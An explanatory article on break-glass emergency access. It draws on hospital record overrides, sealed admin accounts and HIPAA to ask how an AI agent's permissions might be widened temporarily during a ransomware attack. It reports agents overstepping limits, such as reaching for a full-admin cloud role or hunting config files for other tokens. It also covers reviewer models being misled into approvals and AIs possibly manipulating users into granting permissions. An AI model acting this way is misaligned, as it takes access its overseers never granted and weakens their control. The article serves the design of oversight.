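# Break-glass emergency access as a model for widening an AI system's permissions

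## What break-glass access is and how it applies to AI agents

Break-glass access is a prepared procedure for overriding a computer system's normal access rules in an emergency, subject to logging and later review. Hospitals use it to let a doctor or nurse open a patient record that is normally blocked to them. System administrators use it to get back into a network when their ordinary accounts have stopped working. Brucker and Petritsch (2009), in *Extending Access Control Models with Break-glass*, derive the name from fire alarms that require someone to break a glass cover. The comparison is a good one because anyone nearby can reach the alarm without a key, but has to leave broken glass behind.

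An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to work on a task over many steps, with little or no human direction between them. Its operators usually restrict what it may do, and in an emergency those restrictions can block an action that everyone would have wanted. Break-glass access is one model that may also suit AI agents, by lifting some of these restrictions for a short time.

### Why access rules sometimes refuse the right person

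Access control involves two checks on each request. Authentication establishes who is making the request, and authorisation determines what that party may do. NIST, the US standards institute, defines authentication as verifying the identity of "a user, process, or device", and its *authorization* entry covers the privileges of "a user, program, or process". A nurse authenticates herself by typing the right password, while authorisation determines whether she may open a particular patient's chart. Either check can fail in an emergency, and the remedy depends on which one fails.

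Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out much of the vocabulary that security engineers still use. It includes two relevant design principles, which Levchenko's lecture slides, *Principles* (2017), reproduce. Under least privilege, every program and user gets only the permissions the task needs, mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. Under fail-safe defaults, the system refuses anything that nobody has explicitly permitted. The argument for refusing by default is that it makes a designer's mistakes easier to notice. A forgotten permission soon comes to light because somebody is refused, whereas a forgotten prohibition may go unnoticed because it doesn't disrupt normal use.

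That reasoning works well on an ordinary day, but it works less well in an emergency, because the person who discovers the mistaken refusal needs the access immediately.

Large organisations mostly use role-based access control, which attaches permissions to roles such as nurse or administrator rather than to individual employees. David Ferraiolo and Rick Kuhn formalised the scheme in 1992, according to NIST's *Role Based Access Control RBAC* project page. *How to break access control in a controlled manner*, by Ferreira, Cruz-Correia and colleagues, describes the rules at São João hospital in Porto, where more than 500 doctors used the electronic record system every day. Doctors could see all patients' information except the most sensitive, such as HIV or cancer results, which the hospital opened to particular doctors case by case. Nurses were to have read access to the patients of their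 own department. Administrative staff had no access, and a few IT professionals had full access to run the system.

These rules are sensible, but they can fail in an emergency. Suppose a patient collapses in a corridor and the nearest nurse belongs to a different department. The patient's record may list a dangerous allergy, but the system is working as the hospital's security commission intended when it refuses to show the nurse that record.

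The hospital would have to keep adding rules, first for collapses in corridors and then for each new surprise. *Rumpole* (2014), which presents a language for writing break-glass policies, calls it impractical to predict every emergency and encode it correctly. Brucker and Petritsch give another reason to expect trouble in exceptional situations, which involve processes that people seldom use and have therefore barely tested. Loosening the rules for everyone would not solve the problem either. Peisert and Bishop (2010), in *Dynamic, Flexible, and Optimistic Access Control*, explain that too much access invites breaches, while too little amounts to a denial of service against people trying to do their jobs.

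Staff who have no official way to override access rules find other ways around them. Ferreira and colleagues observed that health professionals sometimes walked into the medical records room and read information they had no right to see. The hospital could punish them only if someone happened to see them and found it suspicious. This is probably the best practical argument for break-glass in hospitals, because the realistic alternative was often an override that left no record.

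### The emergency access rule in US law

Under HIPAA, the main US law on the privacy and security of health information, hospitals and other covered organisations must establish "procedures for obtaining necessary electronic protected health information during an emergency". This requirement appears in the *Technical safeguards* section of the Code of Federal Regulations, within the standard on access control and next to the requirement that every user have a unique identifier. The regulation therefore treats emergency access as part of access control, not as an exemption from it.

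ONC, the US government's health IT office, draws the same conclusion from the official explanation that accompanied the rule in 2003. According to that explanation, access controls are still necessary in an emergency, although they may be very different from everyday ones, and organisations should establish the procedures beforehand. ONC also interprets "emergency" broadly, to include ordinary patient care in which timely access to a record becomes critical. It lets organisations decide what counts as an emergency, within the law and the standard of care.

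HIPAA's access standard also limits access to "persons or software programs" that hold access rights, so a program can already hold those rights under the regulation. This is a weak precedent for AI agents, because the wording is more than twenty years old and its drafters presumably had in mind programs that performed one fixed task. Emergency procedures in practice also seem to be written for people. The University at Buffalo's *Emergency Access Procedure Policy (UBIT HIPAA)* (2017) repeats the phrase about software programs when it summarises the law, but provides emergency access only for "authorized workforce members".

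### An override at the moment of use, or a sealed account

Break-glass takes two main forms, and people often use the one name for both.

In patient records, break-glass access is usually an override at the moment of use. In the design for the Porto hospital, a user logs in normally and searches for a patient. If the rules don't allow access, a message explains that the user can still get in by breaking the glass, and that the system will record everything they then do. The screen freezes until the user either backs out or agrees and picks a reason. If the user goes ahead, the system notifies whoever is responsible for that user. Ferreira and colleagues described the design before the hospital had fully put it into use, so their account is evidence of how an override is supposed to work, but provides little evidence of how well it works.

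Many American hospitals can switch on a version of break-glass access in their record systems, according to the American Medical Association. Before opening a chart under heightened restrictions, the user must enter additional authentication information and document a specific business reason, and compliance staff monitor each access. These charts may well belong to colleagues, since many health care employees are also patients where they work. Saltzer and Schroeder had already called this kind of step a prescript, a rule that someone must follow before getting access. It discourages abuse by making room for human judgment about the need.

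In system administration the usual form is a sealed account, also called an emergency account: a powerful account that administrators create in advance, keep unused and release only in an emergency. This form, too, has roots in hospitals. The Joint NEMA/COCIR/JIRA Security and Privacy Committee's *Break-Glass* (2004), a white paper from the American, European and Japanese trade bodies for medical imaging, dealt with cases in which an operator cannot complete the normal authentication or the authentication itself is not working properly. Brucker and Petritsch summarise its procedure in four steps:

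1. Create the emergency accounts in advance, so that there is time to think about what each account may do and what audit trail it will leave.
2. Distribute the accounts so that people can get at them in time. The details might be on a printed page, a magnetic-stripe card, a smart card or a token.
3. Monitor their use. Someone examines the audit trail regularly, and the system can also alert the security administrator as soon as an account becomes active.
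4. Clean up after each use, following an established procedure.

Microsoft's advice to administrators of Entra ID, its service for managing sign-ins across an organisation, clearly derives from this. It recommends that an organisation keep at least two emergency accounts, store their credentials in fireproof safes in separate places, send an alert whenever someone signs in with one, and afterwards establish whether the sign-in was for a drill, a real emergency or misuse. Most of the situations Microsoft lists are failures of authentication, such as a mobile network outage that stops administrators from receiving their login codes. In one other situation, every administrator needs someone's approval before using administrator powers, and nobody is left who can give it.

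The two forms address different problems. When a nurse overrides a refusal, the system has identified her correctly but its rules deny her access. When an administrator opens the safe, it is often because the system cannot recognise any of its rightful administrators. The forms also differ in how much access they give. An override can open one patient's record, while Microsoft's emergency accounts carry the Global Administrator role, which has very broad powers over the whole organisation's sign-in system.

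Brucker and Petritsch, who build a formal model of overrides, prefer to avoid sealed accounts because such accounts take work to administer and can be lost or stolen. This seems right for patient records. But an override requires a working system, so it is less useful to an administrator whose sign-in service is down.

### An AI agent in a ransomware attack

Access control for AI agents builds on familiar ideas such as *least privilege*, which NIST's entry extends to "processes acting on behalf of users", a fair description of an agent. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a guide to preparing for AI systems slipping out of human control, defines permissions as what determines which actions a system may take. It recommends restricting each system to the minimum permissions its task needs. Developers and users enforce such limits in several layers, and *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026)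 surveys 21 papers and open-source systems on user-set permissions alone.

Permission escalation here means the authorised widening of what an AI agent may do. Security engineers generally use a similar term, "privilege escalation", for an attack in which an intruder gains rights that nobody meant to give. If an agent becomes able to do more without anyone's authorisation, that is unauthorised escalation.

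Suppose ransomware, malicious software that encrypts files so that criminals can demand payment for unlocking them, has begun to spread through a hospital's network at night. The hospital runs a defensive AI agent that is allowed to read security alerts and propose actions. It is not allowed to isolate machines (cut them off from the network) or disable user accounts to stop the attackers from using stolen logins. The agent has proposed doing both, but no administrator has answered yet.

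Waiting could cause serious harm. In October 2026 a cybersecurity incident forced the University of New Mexico's health system to send ambulances elsewhere and cancel appointments at more than 30 clinics, according to Associated Press' *A cybersecurity issue forces a major New Mexico hospital to divert patients* (2026). For a time the state had no emergency department that could treat the most serious injuries. The nature of the incident was not immediately clear and it may not have been ransomware, but ransomware can do the same kind of damage for longer. SC Media's *Why ransomware is so dangerous for healthcare* describes hospitals relying for weeks on paper procedures meant to last hours, with doctors treating patients without medication lists or allergy information.

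The case is hard because acting can also do harm, since isolating a system takes it out of service. When University Hospitals, a health system in the Cleveland area, detected unusual activity on its servers, it disconnected its own systems from the internet. News 5 Cleveland's *University Hospitals confirms cybersecurity incident caused outage, some services still disrupted* reports that the hospitals rescheduled appointments and elective procedures, and that patients still couldn't use the online portal the following week. Disconnecting may have been the right decision. But an agent that isolated the wrong machines because of a false alarm could cause similar disruption for no benefit, and an agent that disabled the wrong accounts could lock out the doctors on shift.

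The agent's position resembles both forms of break-glass. The system can identify the agent, but its rules deny the request, as with the nurse in the corridor. The people who could approve the request are also out of reach, as in the last of Microsoft's situations. So the hospital might copy the override and let the agent declare an emergency, give a reason and go ahead. Or it might copy the sealed account and have a person on site, perhaps a duty manager with no technical training, release a credential for the agent to use.

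Published designs differ on how much room they leave for agents to get emergency access. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026), in which a broker program carries out an agent's changes only under a valid certificate, reserves its break-glass path for human operators and keeps the credentials unavailable to agents. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) would give agents standing permissions for routine tasks that are easy to reverse. In high-stakes settings such as healthcare, permissions would adapt to the risk, with automated revocation. Under that scheme, an agent might get wider permissions during an attack, though the high stakes could equally justify narrower ones.

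A reason for the stricter choice is that break-glass was developed for people, and it works largely because the person who overrides a rule can expect to answer for it. Brucker and Petritsch describe the user who confirms an override as "willing to accept the responsibilities in case of misuse". It is not obvious what would replace that willingness in an AI agent. If a human releases the credential, a person is again responsible, but that person may not be well informed. *The Loss of Control Playbook* warns that highly capable AI systems might manipulate insufficiently informed users into granting additional permissions, and a duty manager who knows about the attack only from the agent's summary would be poorly placed to notice.

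Other parts of the procedure depend less on who holds the permission. A credential that can isolate machines in one building and expires after sixty minutes constrains an AI agent much as it constrains a person, provided the agent cannot use it to get another credential. The hospital therefore needs to work out which parts of break-glass, from declaring an emergency to the review the next day, would make it safe enough to widen the agent's permissions for an hour.

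## How AI agents' permissions are limited and widened today

The hospital's defensive agent cannot isolate machines, and any one of several restrictions could be enough to stop it. The model may have learned in training to refuse such requests. A second model may check requests and block this one. The program that runs the agent may have a rule against the command, the network may block it, or the agent may lack a login for the system that controls the machines. Anyone who wants to widen the agent's permissions for an hour has to know which of these restrictions apply, because lifting one leaves the others in place.

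The company that developed the model controls the first three layers in this table, and the organisation that runs the agent mostly controls the other three.

| Layer | Who can widen it | How fast, and for how long | Can it change during an incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The developer | Needs another round of training; lasts as long as the customer uses that model | No, though the customer can switch to another model it already has access to |
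| Classifiers | The developer | Fast in principle; lasts until the developer changes its mind | Not by the customer |
| Account tiers for vetted users | The developer, then the customer's administrator | Needs a review first; after that it is a standing entitlement | Yes, if the customer got approval beforehand |
| Rules on each tool call | The user or an administrator | Seconds; lasts for one action, one session or until someone edits the settings | Yes, unless an administrator has locked them |
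| Sandbox and network limits | The user or an administrator | Seconds for one action, longer for a change of company policy | Partly |
| Credentials for outside systems | Whoever administers the outside system | Varies; lasts until the credential expires or someone revokes it | Yes, if that person is reachable |

Wang (2026) argues for roughly this division in *Final Authority in AI Governance*. Developers see dangerous capabilities first, so they should limit what models can do. But a developer doesn't know a customer's contracts, regulators or approval chain, so the final decision on a particular action should belong to the organisation that bears the consequences. This argument is convincing for isolating a machine, since the hospital suffers if the agent picks the wrong one, but less so for a model's ability to write attack code, because most victims of misuse would be outside the hospital.

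### Restrictions that only the developer can lift

A trained refusal is a model's learned tendency to decline certain requests. Because it is part of the model, no setting turns it off. When OpenAI wanted to offer security teams a model that refused less, it trained GPT-5.6-Cyber, which builds on the general model GPT-5.6 Sol and was released in August 2026. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday*, OpenAI trained it to discover unknown vulnerabilities, develop chains of exploits, and refuse fewer of the risky requests that attackers and defenders both make. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had met high refusal rates across the leading models.

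Retraining a model takes far too long to help in an emergency. If a hospital's agent refuses to analyze a ransomware sample at three in the morning, the hospital's only option is to switch to another model, if it already has access to one.

Classifiers, separate models that check inputs or outputs and block dangerous ones, are easier to change. In June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, used them to make two products from one model. According to The Hacker News (2026), the public version, Claude Fable 5, passes flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (training one model on another's answers) to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model with the cyber safeguards lifted, and Anthropic offered it only to vetted cyber defenders and operators of critical infrastructure. The later Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also share one underlying model,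 according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

Anthropic can move a customer from one version to the other without retraining, so in principle it could do so within minutes. But the customer cannot make the switch alone, and Anthropic may not be free to make it either. Mythos 5 became unavailable for a time, and Anthropic restored it to a set of US organisations only after the US government had lifted export controls and given its approval. A hospital whose emergency plan depended on that model would have needed a second plan.

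### Vetted access for cyber defenders

Developers mostly handle this problem by vetting defenders in advance. OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, Daybreak, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue covers work such as malware analysis and incident response, and OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* recommends it as the starting point for most defenders. Daybreak Red covers advanced security assessments and vulnerability research. OpenAI may require applicants to describe their security capabilities and the work they want to do, and it reviews requests before enabling anything.

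Access requirements are stricter for more capable models. Under Blue, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol refuse fewer requests than usual. GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards under Blue and refuses less only under Red. The specialised GPT-6 Cyber requires Red plus a separate approval, and customers who use it through OpenAI's API must connect from an approved IP address.

OpenAI leaves the reduced refusals off by default, even after approval. An administrator enables them for particular users or projects, and in the Codex app the user must then turn on a switch before making a request. This resembles break-glass access in that the hospital could apply in a quiet month, leave the switch off and turn it on during an attack. But an approved user may also turn it on when there is no emergency, since OpenAI's condition is that the work is authorised and defensive. A hospital that first applies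 while ransomware is spreading has to wait for the usual review, as OpenAI's instructions for Daybreak include no faster route.

Such a hospital might do better to hire a security firm that already has access. OpenAI lets approved partners use its restricted models on a client's behalf, with safeguards that can include identity checks, a defined scope, logging and human oversight. The access does not pass to the client.

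Anthropic's equivalent is the Cyber Verification Program, which at first gave vetted defenders reduced safeguards on the Opus and Sonnet models, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Security teams can now apply through it for Mythos 5.2. By default, customers of the Mythos models must let Anthropic retain their data for 30 days for safety monitoring. A hospital would want its lawyers to review this requirement before an attack, since the data may include patient records.

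Vetted access changes what the model will help with, but not what the agent can do on the hospital's machines, which depends on the remaining layers.

### Rules on each tool call

An agent acts through tool calls, which are requests to run a command, edit a file or contact a service. The most thoroughly documented rules for tool calls come from coding agents, which write and run software. In Anthropic's Claude Code, a user or administrator can write allow rules, which let a call go ahead, ask rules, which make the program check with the user, and deny rules, which block the call. Anthropic explains that Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, so a narrow allow rule cannot make an exception to a broad deny rule. If the hospital had denied every command for a cloud service, allowing one of them during an attack would have no effect until somebody removed the deny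 rule.

Claude Code enforces these rules itself, so the model cannot override them by argument. The model may still bypass them by accident, because they match the text of a command. For example, a rule against commands that begin with "git push" (which uploads code) misses "git -C . push", which does the same thing. Anthropic warns that such rules are not a security boundary and recommends using a sandbox when a restriction must hold.

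A permission mode sets what happens to actions that the rules do not cover:

- Manual mode asks the user before most edits, commands and network connections.
- In acceptEdits mode, the agent can edit files in its working directory without asking.
- Plan mode makes the agent research and propose changes before it edits anything.
- Auto mode has a classifier review actions in the user's place.
- In dontAsk mode, Claude Code refuses anything that would have needed a prompt.
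- The bypassPermissions mode skips almost all prompts and safety checks, although deny rules still apply.

A user can change modes during a session by pressing two keys, but can switch to bypassPermissions this way only if the session started with that option available. Administrators can disable auto mode and bypassPermissions for a whole organisation. If an organisation has applied Anthropic's HIPAA configuration, sessions start in Manual mode unless someone has chosen otherwise.

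How long an approval lasts depends on what the user approved. A plain "yes" covers one action. If the user adds "don't ask again", an approval for editing files lasts until the session ends, while an approval for a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) becomes a permanent rule for that project. In auto mode, the user can also clear a blocked action by writing a message that names both the action and what makes it dangerous. The message normally covers that action once.

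In auto mode, if a user tells the agent to wait for a review before deploying a change, the classifier blocks deployment until the user lifts the instruction, even if the agent judges that the condition has been met. In a break-glass emergency, the same rule would prevent the hospital's agent from deciding for itself that the attack had become serious enough to proceed. However, the classifier rereads the instruction from the conversation each time, so it can lose the instruction when the program shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic advises users who want a guarantee to write a deny rule.

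### How people answer permission prompts

When users are asked to approve each of an agent's actions separately, they approve nearly all of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an acceptance rate of 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. These rates alone don't prove that users are careless, since most of the commands were probably harmless.

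Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work in a test environment without knowing which part of their behaviour was under study. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

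These figures may exaggerate the problem. The testers had no project of their own to lose, and Anthropic published the results to justify making auto mode the default. But fatigue would explain the decline over a session, and it would also affect a duty manager who spends a night approving containment steps. More encouragingly, when Claude Code presented whole plans for approval, users rejected 39% of them. So the hospital would probably get more careful decisions by asking the duty manager to approve one plan, such as isolating the machines on two named wards, than by asking about every command.

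Many users get rid of permission prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypassPermissions mode, and by June 2026 nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule pre-approving some shell commands. Many of these rules were broad enough to permit practically anything.

Anthropic has responded by moving the decision from the user to a classifier. In October 2026 it announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. But in an earlier test, the classifier missed 17% of the 52 real cases Anthropic had collected in which an agent went beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had consented to. That mistake could easily recur in an emergency, when someone may tell the agent to do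 whatever it takes.

Anthropic also hides the agent's explanations from the classifier so that they can't lead it to a bad decision. This is sensible, but it means the classifier can't take into account any reason the agent gives for an override. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the session has no way to ask anyone, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent continues with whatever else it can do.

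### Sandboxes and network limits

A sandbox is a set of limits that the operating system enforces on a running program. According to *Agent approvals & security*, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works in a sandbox where it can write only to the current workspace and has no network access. A separate approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask for approval. Under the "on-request" policy, it asks when it needs to go beyond the sandbox's limits.

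The reviewer can be the user or another AI agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions from OpenAI's internal use. Codex carried out 9,280 inside the sandbox and asked permission for the other 720. The reviewing agent approved 713 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and stopped and asked the user after the other three.

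Many of the requests were ordinary network calls or simple scripts, so the 99% approval rate is not necessarily alarming. In the synthetic tests, which are more informative, the reviewer denied 90.3% of cases in which an agent went too far, for example by weakening security settings or doing something irreversible. Trębacz and colleagues also found that testers could mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and they warn against treating it as a guarantee.

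An organisation can set limits that users cannot lift. In its own deployment, OpenAI requires Codex to run in a sandbox, and the network policy allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Administrators can also write the reviewer's policy, which takes precedence over a user's own, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. These limits protect against a careless user. They would also restrict the hospital's duty manager, who could approve a single connection but would need an administrator to change the policy.

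Claude Code grants unusually narrow network access. When a sandboxed command needs to reach the internet, the agent lists the hosts to contact, and the classifier reviews the list together with the command. If the classifier approves, Anthropic allows access to those hosts for that command only.

### Credentials for outside systems

Even outside its sandbox, the agent can do little to another system without a credential that the system accepts, such as a password, key or token. Many online services use OAuth, a standard in which a token carries named scopes, for example permission to read a calendar but not to change it. A program that needs a further scope asks the user to approve it and, if the user agrees, receives a new token. The Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to outside tools, builds on OAuth for tools that the agent reaches over the web. A new scope can take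 effect in seconds if the right person is there to approve it. How long it lasts depends on the service, and some services let a program renew its token without asking again.

Credentials need particular care because one can lead to another. In one incident that Anthropic reports from its own offices, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control over the cloud account, and auto mode stopped it. In another, an agent met a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other tokens. As far as Anthropic's descriptions show, the agent in each case was only trying to finish its task. An agent responding to a ransomware attack would have even more reason to look for more access, so the credentials it can find matter as much as those it has been given.

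### Stopping for a higher authority

Some researchers have proposed schemes that are not tied to one company's coding agent. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes a "reasoning plane" that decides whether an agent may proceed with an action, and four other planes that enforce the decision on the network, identities, devices and data. The system can intervene at seven points, from when the agent forms a plan to when it completes the audit record. The six possible interventions are pause, escalate, narrow, modify, defer and rollback.

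"Escalate" is the most relevant here. If a plan exceeds a risk threshold, the system suspends the agent, keeps its current state and sends a summary of the plan to a higher authority, which can be a person, an agent with more authority or an external workflow. The agent resumes only when the authority responds.

Tallam gives "pause" an optional timeout and "defer" a deadline, but the definition of "escalate" includes neither, which leaves open what happens if nobody responds. With its administrators asleep, the hospital's agent would keep waiting. The hospital could reduce the risk by naming a second authority who is always on site.

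That person might not be able to help, though. In Tallam's architecture, an agent has only the permissions that everyone in the chain of delegation holds. If a duty manager with no rights over the network delegates a task to the agent, the agent gets none either. None of the six interventions adds to an agent's capabilities, so someone who has the missing permission must first grant it. Each capability can have its own expiry, so the architecture could accommodate a one-hour grant. Tallam tested the core of the decision engine, which applied the delegation rule correctly in every trial, but left a full test with live agents to later work.

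Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, divide rules into hard and soft. When an agent breaks a hard rule, the system must block the action or refer it to a person. Breaking a soft rule only produces a warning, which the system can weigh against the context before it allows the action or refers it. Their hard rules cover reading secret keys, overwriting a project's history and making large payments, while a soft rule covers trading in volatile stocks. They have not yet validated the proposed framework in production.

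A person can waive some of the rules that are called "hard". Cheng and colleagues list blocking access to credential files as a hard rule, but their sample code for a rule of this kind asks for human approval. Anthropic's "hard denies" are stricter. For instance, auto mode's classifier should never approve sending secrets outside the organisation, whatever the user says in the conversation. A user who insists has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. It would be useful for the hospital to decide in advance which hard rules a person can waive. The duty manager could be allowed to waive a rule against isolating a ward's machines, while a rule against copying patient records to an outside server could apply even in an emergency.

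### How close current practice comes to an emergency grant

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly widen permissions by giving vetted customers standing access or by letting someone approve a single action. Neither method grants temporary access tied to an emergency. Some arrangements come closer, but Daybreak's switch lasts only for one request, a file-editing approval for one session, and a grant of network access for one command. Nobody has to declare an emergency to use them.

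A good deal of widening fits neither description. Users start a quarter of Claude Code sessions with almost every check turned off, which gives their agents standing access without anyone having vetted the agents for it. These proportions come from coding agents and may not hold for other kinds of agent, such as a hospital's security agent, which may run under very different rules. Developers may also have unpublished emergency arrangements with large customers.

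Even so, the hospital could assemble a temporary grant from existing parts. It could get vetted access in advance, write a second set of rules that permits isolating machines in particular buildings, and let the duty manager switch the agent to those rules. It would have to decide for itself what justifies the switch, and make sure that someone or something switches the agent back.

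## Declaring an emergency and stating a reason

In a hospital records system, the clinician who wants access usually declares the emergency herself. The system prompts her for a reason, but nobody has to approve it before the record opens. If the hospital copied this arrangement for its defensive AI agent, the agent itself would decide when an attack was serious enough to start isolating machines.

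### One override, step by step

Suppose a doctor at São João hospital in Porto wants to read a patient's genetic test report. Portuguese law reserves these reports for professionals who specialise in genetics, and the hospital's board and ethics commission decided who belongs to that group. The doctor doesn't. Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues, in *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses*, describe the procedure that the hospital has used since May 2009:

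1. The system holds back the report and opens a warning window, which explains the break-glass procedure, the law behind it and the possible consequences of going ahead.
2. The doctor can back out by pressing a button labelled "I don't want to see this report" or by closing the window.
3. If she continues, she has to give a reason. She can select "I belong or should belong to the authorised group", select a statement that she needs the report urgently, or type a reason of her own.
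4. The report opens, and the system logs the access.

The alert to whoever is responsible for the user can go out by email, text message or phone.

Other hospitals add further steps to emergency access. *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (Hystad, 2014), a master's thesis on access control in Norwegian hospitals, lists the most common ones. The user retypes her password, which makes it harder to use a session that a colleague left open. The override opens only part of the record, so she has to repeat it for other parts, and the access ends after a set time.

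Norwegian hospitals also separate emergencies from ordinary gaps in the rules. In the record system from DIPS, the country's largest supplier, "green-light access" is for legitimate needs that were not foreseen in the rules. The user picks a reason from a list, which has fifteen options as standard, including teaching, research and an enquiry from the patient's relatives. "Blue-light access" is for emergencies. The user must type a reason, and the system then opens nearly all of the patient's medical data, within limits each hospital sets.

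### Why hospitals let the clinician decide

Designers of railway signalling, nuclear control and banking systems generally follow the rule "when in doubt, deny", but Hystad writes that the rule in health care is "when in doubt, allow". The main reason, according to Yeng, Nweke and colleagues (2021) in *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, is that refusing legitimate access can worsen a patient's condition and even cause death. They call this kind of override, which needs nobody else's consent, "self-authorization".

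The clinician is also well placed to judge whether there is an emergency, because she can see the patient. A supervisor on the phone would mostly have to rely on her account. Rostad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), adds that in a crisis, getting the information matters more than protecting privacy.

This flexibility weakens patient privacy. Hystad cites a survey by Andresen and Aasland of 395 Norwegian doctors, medical secretaries and radiographers, in which 17.6% admitted reading a patient's record at least once without a professional reason. But 26.5% said that a lack of access had stopped them from doing parts of their job, which is why a hospital might hesitate to tighten its rules. The survey covered access in general, so it doesn't show how much of the snooping involved overrides.

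The trade-off looks acceptable partly because these overrides only reveal information. A doctor who opens the wrong chart has invaded someone's privacy, which is serious, but she hasn't interrupted anyone's treatment.

### How often Norwegian staff overrode the rules

Hospitals introduced overrides for exceptional cases, but staff soon used them in many other cases. In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, Rostad and Edsberg (2006) examined the access logs of a hospital that relied heavily on overrides. They concluded that staff used overrides too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions.

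Haigh, Payne and Epstein (2007) summarise the conference presentation of the study in *Review of the ACSAC, the Annual Security Applications Conference*. The logs came from DocuLive, a patient record system made by Siemens, and about 25% of accesses were overrides. That figure counts accesses, so it could reflect moderate use by many employees or very heavy use by a few. Haigh and colleagues add that the overrides were concentrated in certain wards. Overrides could still have been widespread if staff in most wards used them sometimes and staff in a few used them constantly.

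Rostad later studied eight hospitals in central Norway that used the same record system. According to Hystad, staff there used the general override 54,096 times in one month, or 17% of all record views. They used the emergency override 67 times, which Hystad gives as 0.07%. The two percentages cannot refer to the same total, since the first implies about 318,000 views and the second about 96,000. The counts are more useful, and show roughly 800 general overrides for every declared emergency.

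A separate project at Rikshospitalet, a large hospital in Oslo, found that about 15% of the documents staff opened involved the general override. Because this figure is a share of documents, the sequence 25%, 17% and 15% does not show a steady improvement. All three figures indicate that overriding the rules was a routine part of the working day.

Most of these overrides were probably legitimate. Hystad describes patients who move back and forth between departments as their diagnosis changes. Each move can bring in a clinician the rules don't cover, who then has to override them to do ordinary work.

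### What people enter as a reason

When staff override the rules many times a week, they stop thinking about the reason they give. In the Rikshospitalet project, a third of the heaviest users did not consciously choose a reason from the list. The project also included interviews with 17 employees who used the override a lot. About half found it irritating, and the others said you get used to it.

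In the Porto logs, people outside the authorised group went ahead with 3,071 overrides to read genetic reports between May 2009 and December 2012. They selected urgency as the reason in 40% of cases and membership of the authorised group in 27%, and typed their own reason in the other 33%. In 525 of the 1,008 typed reasons, users wrote that they were the patient's doctor and had requested the test. That is a good reason, and the hospital could check it against its records of who ordered each test.

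Ferreira and colleagues also looked at the three people who overrode the rules most often. One selected urgency in 134 of 137 overrides, another claimed to belong to the authorised group in all 131, and the third typed that they had asked for the test in 124 of 126. Each statement may have been true every time, but such repetitive reasons would not help a supervisor find an improper access.

The warning itself probably prevented fewer accesses than Ferreira and colleagues claim, because they count every abandoned attempt as one. Before the hospital introduced the warning, people outside the group succeeded every time. Afterwards, they abandoned 45% of their 5,608 attempts when they saw it. In 93% of those cases the user closed the window, and Ferreira and colleagues note that some users may have taken the warning for an error and started again. One of the three heaviest users abandoned about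 half of their attempts and still completed 131, which doesn't suggest that the warning put them off.

People outside the group made 84% of all accesses to genetic reports before the warning was introduced, and 84% of the successful ones afterwards. The warning may well have stopped some idle curiosity, but people who weren't supposed to need these reports still accounted for most of the access to them.

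Overrides have also become routine in places where they do more than reveal information. An automated dispensing cabinet stores medicines on a ward and tracks who takes them. Its override typically lets a nurse remove a medicine before a pharmacist has reviewed the order. Jung, Walsh and colleagues (2025) reviewed 54 publications on these cabinets in *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*. In one of those publications, Aschenbrenner and colleagues warn that frequent overrides outside emergencies compromise patient safety and contribute to medication errors. Their warning is a call for vigilance, so it is weaker evidence than the access logs. But these overrides can physically harm a patient, and in that respect the cabinet is a closer match for an agent that can disconnect machines.

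### Turning frequent reasons into ordinary rules

Rostad and Edsberg proposed learning from the overrides. Many of the logged reasons were uninformative, but the hospital could use the others to find ways to meet the same needs without an override. In Porto, a rule letting doctors read the results of tests they ordered could have replaced up to 525 overrides, or about one in six. The law on genetic information might not permit that rule, and Ferreira and colleagues suspect that the law doesn't match how care works in practice.

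Norway has taken the idea further with decision-based access. *Fact sheet 14 Access control* explains that a decision to treat the patient must exist before anyone can open the record, and that access depends more on the employee's involvement with that patient than on their role. In an example Hystad reproduces from the national standard, a surgeon decides that a patient should return for a check-up in a year and enters this in the record. A year later, the entry gives access to the colleague who carries out the check-up. DIPS opens the record without prompting for a reason when one of sixteen such conditions is met, for instance when the patient is currently admitted or on the operating list.

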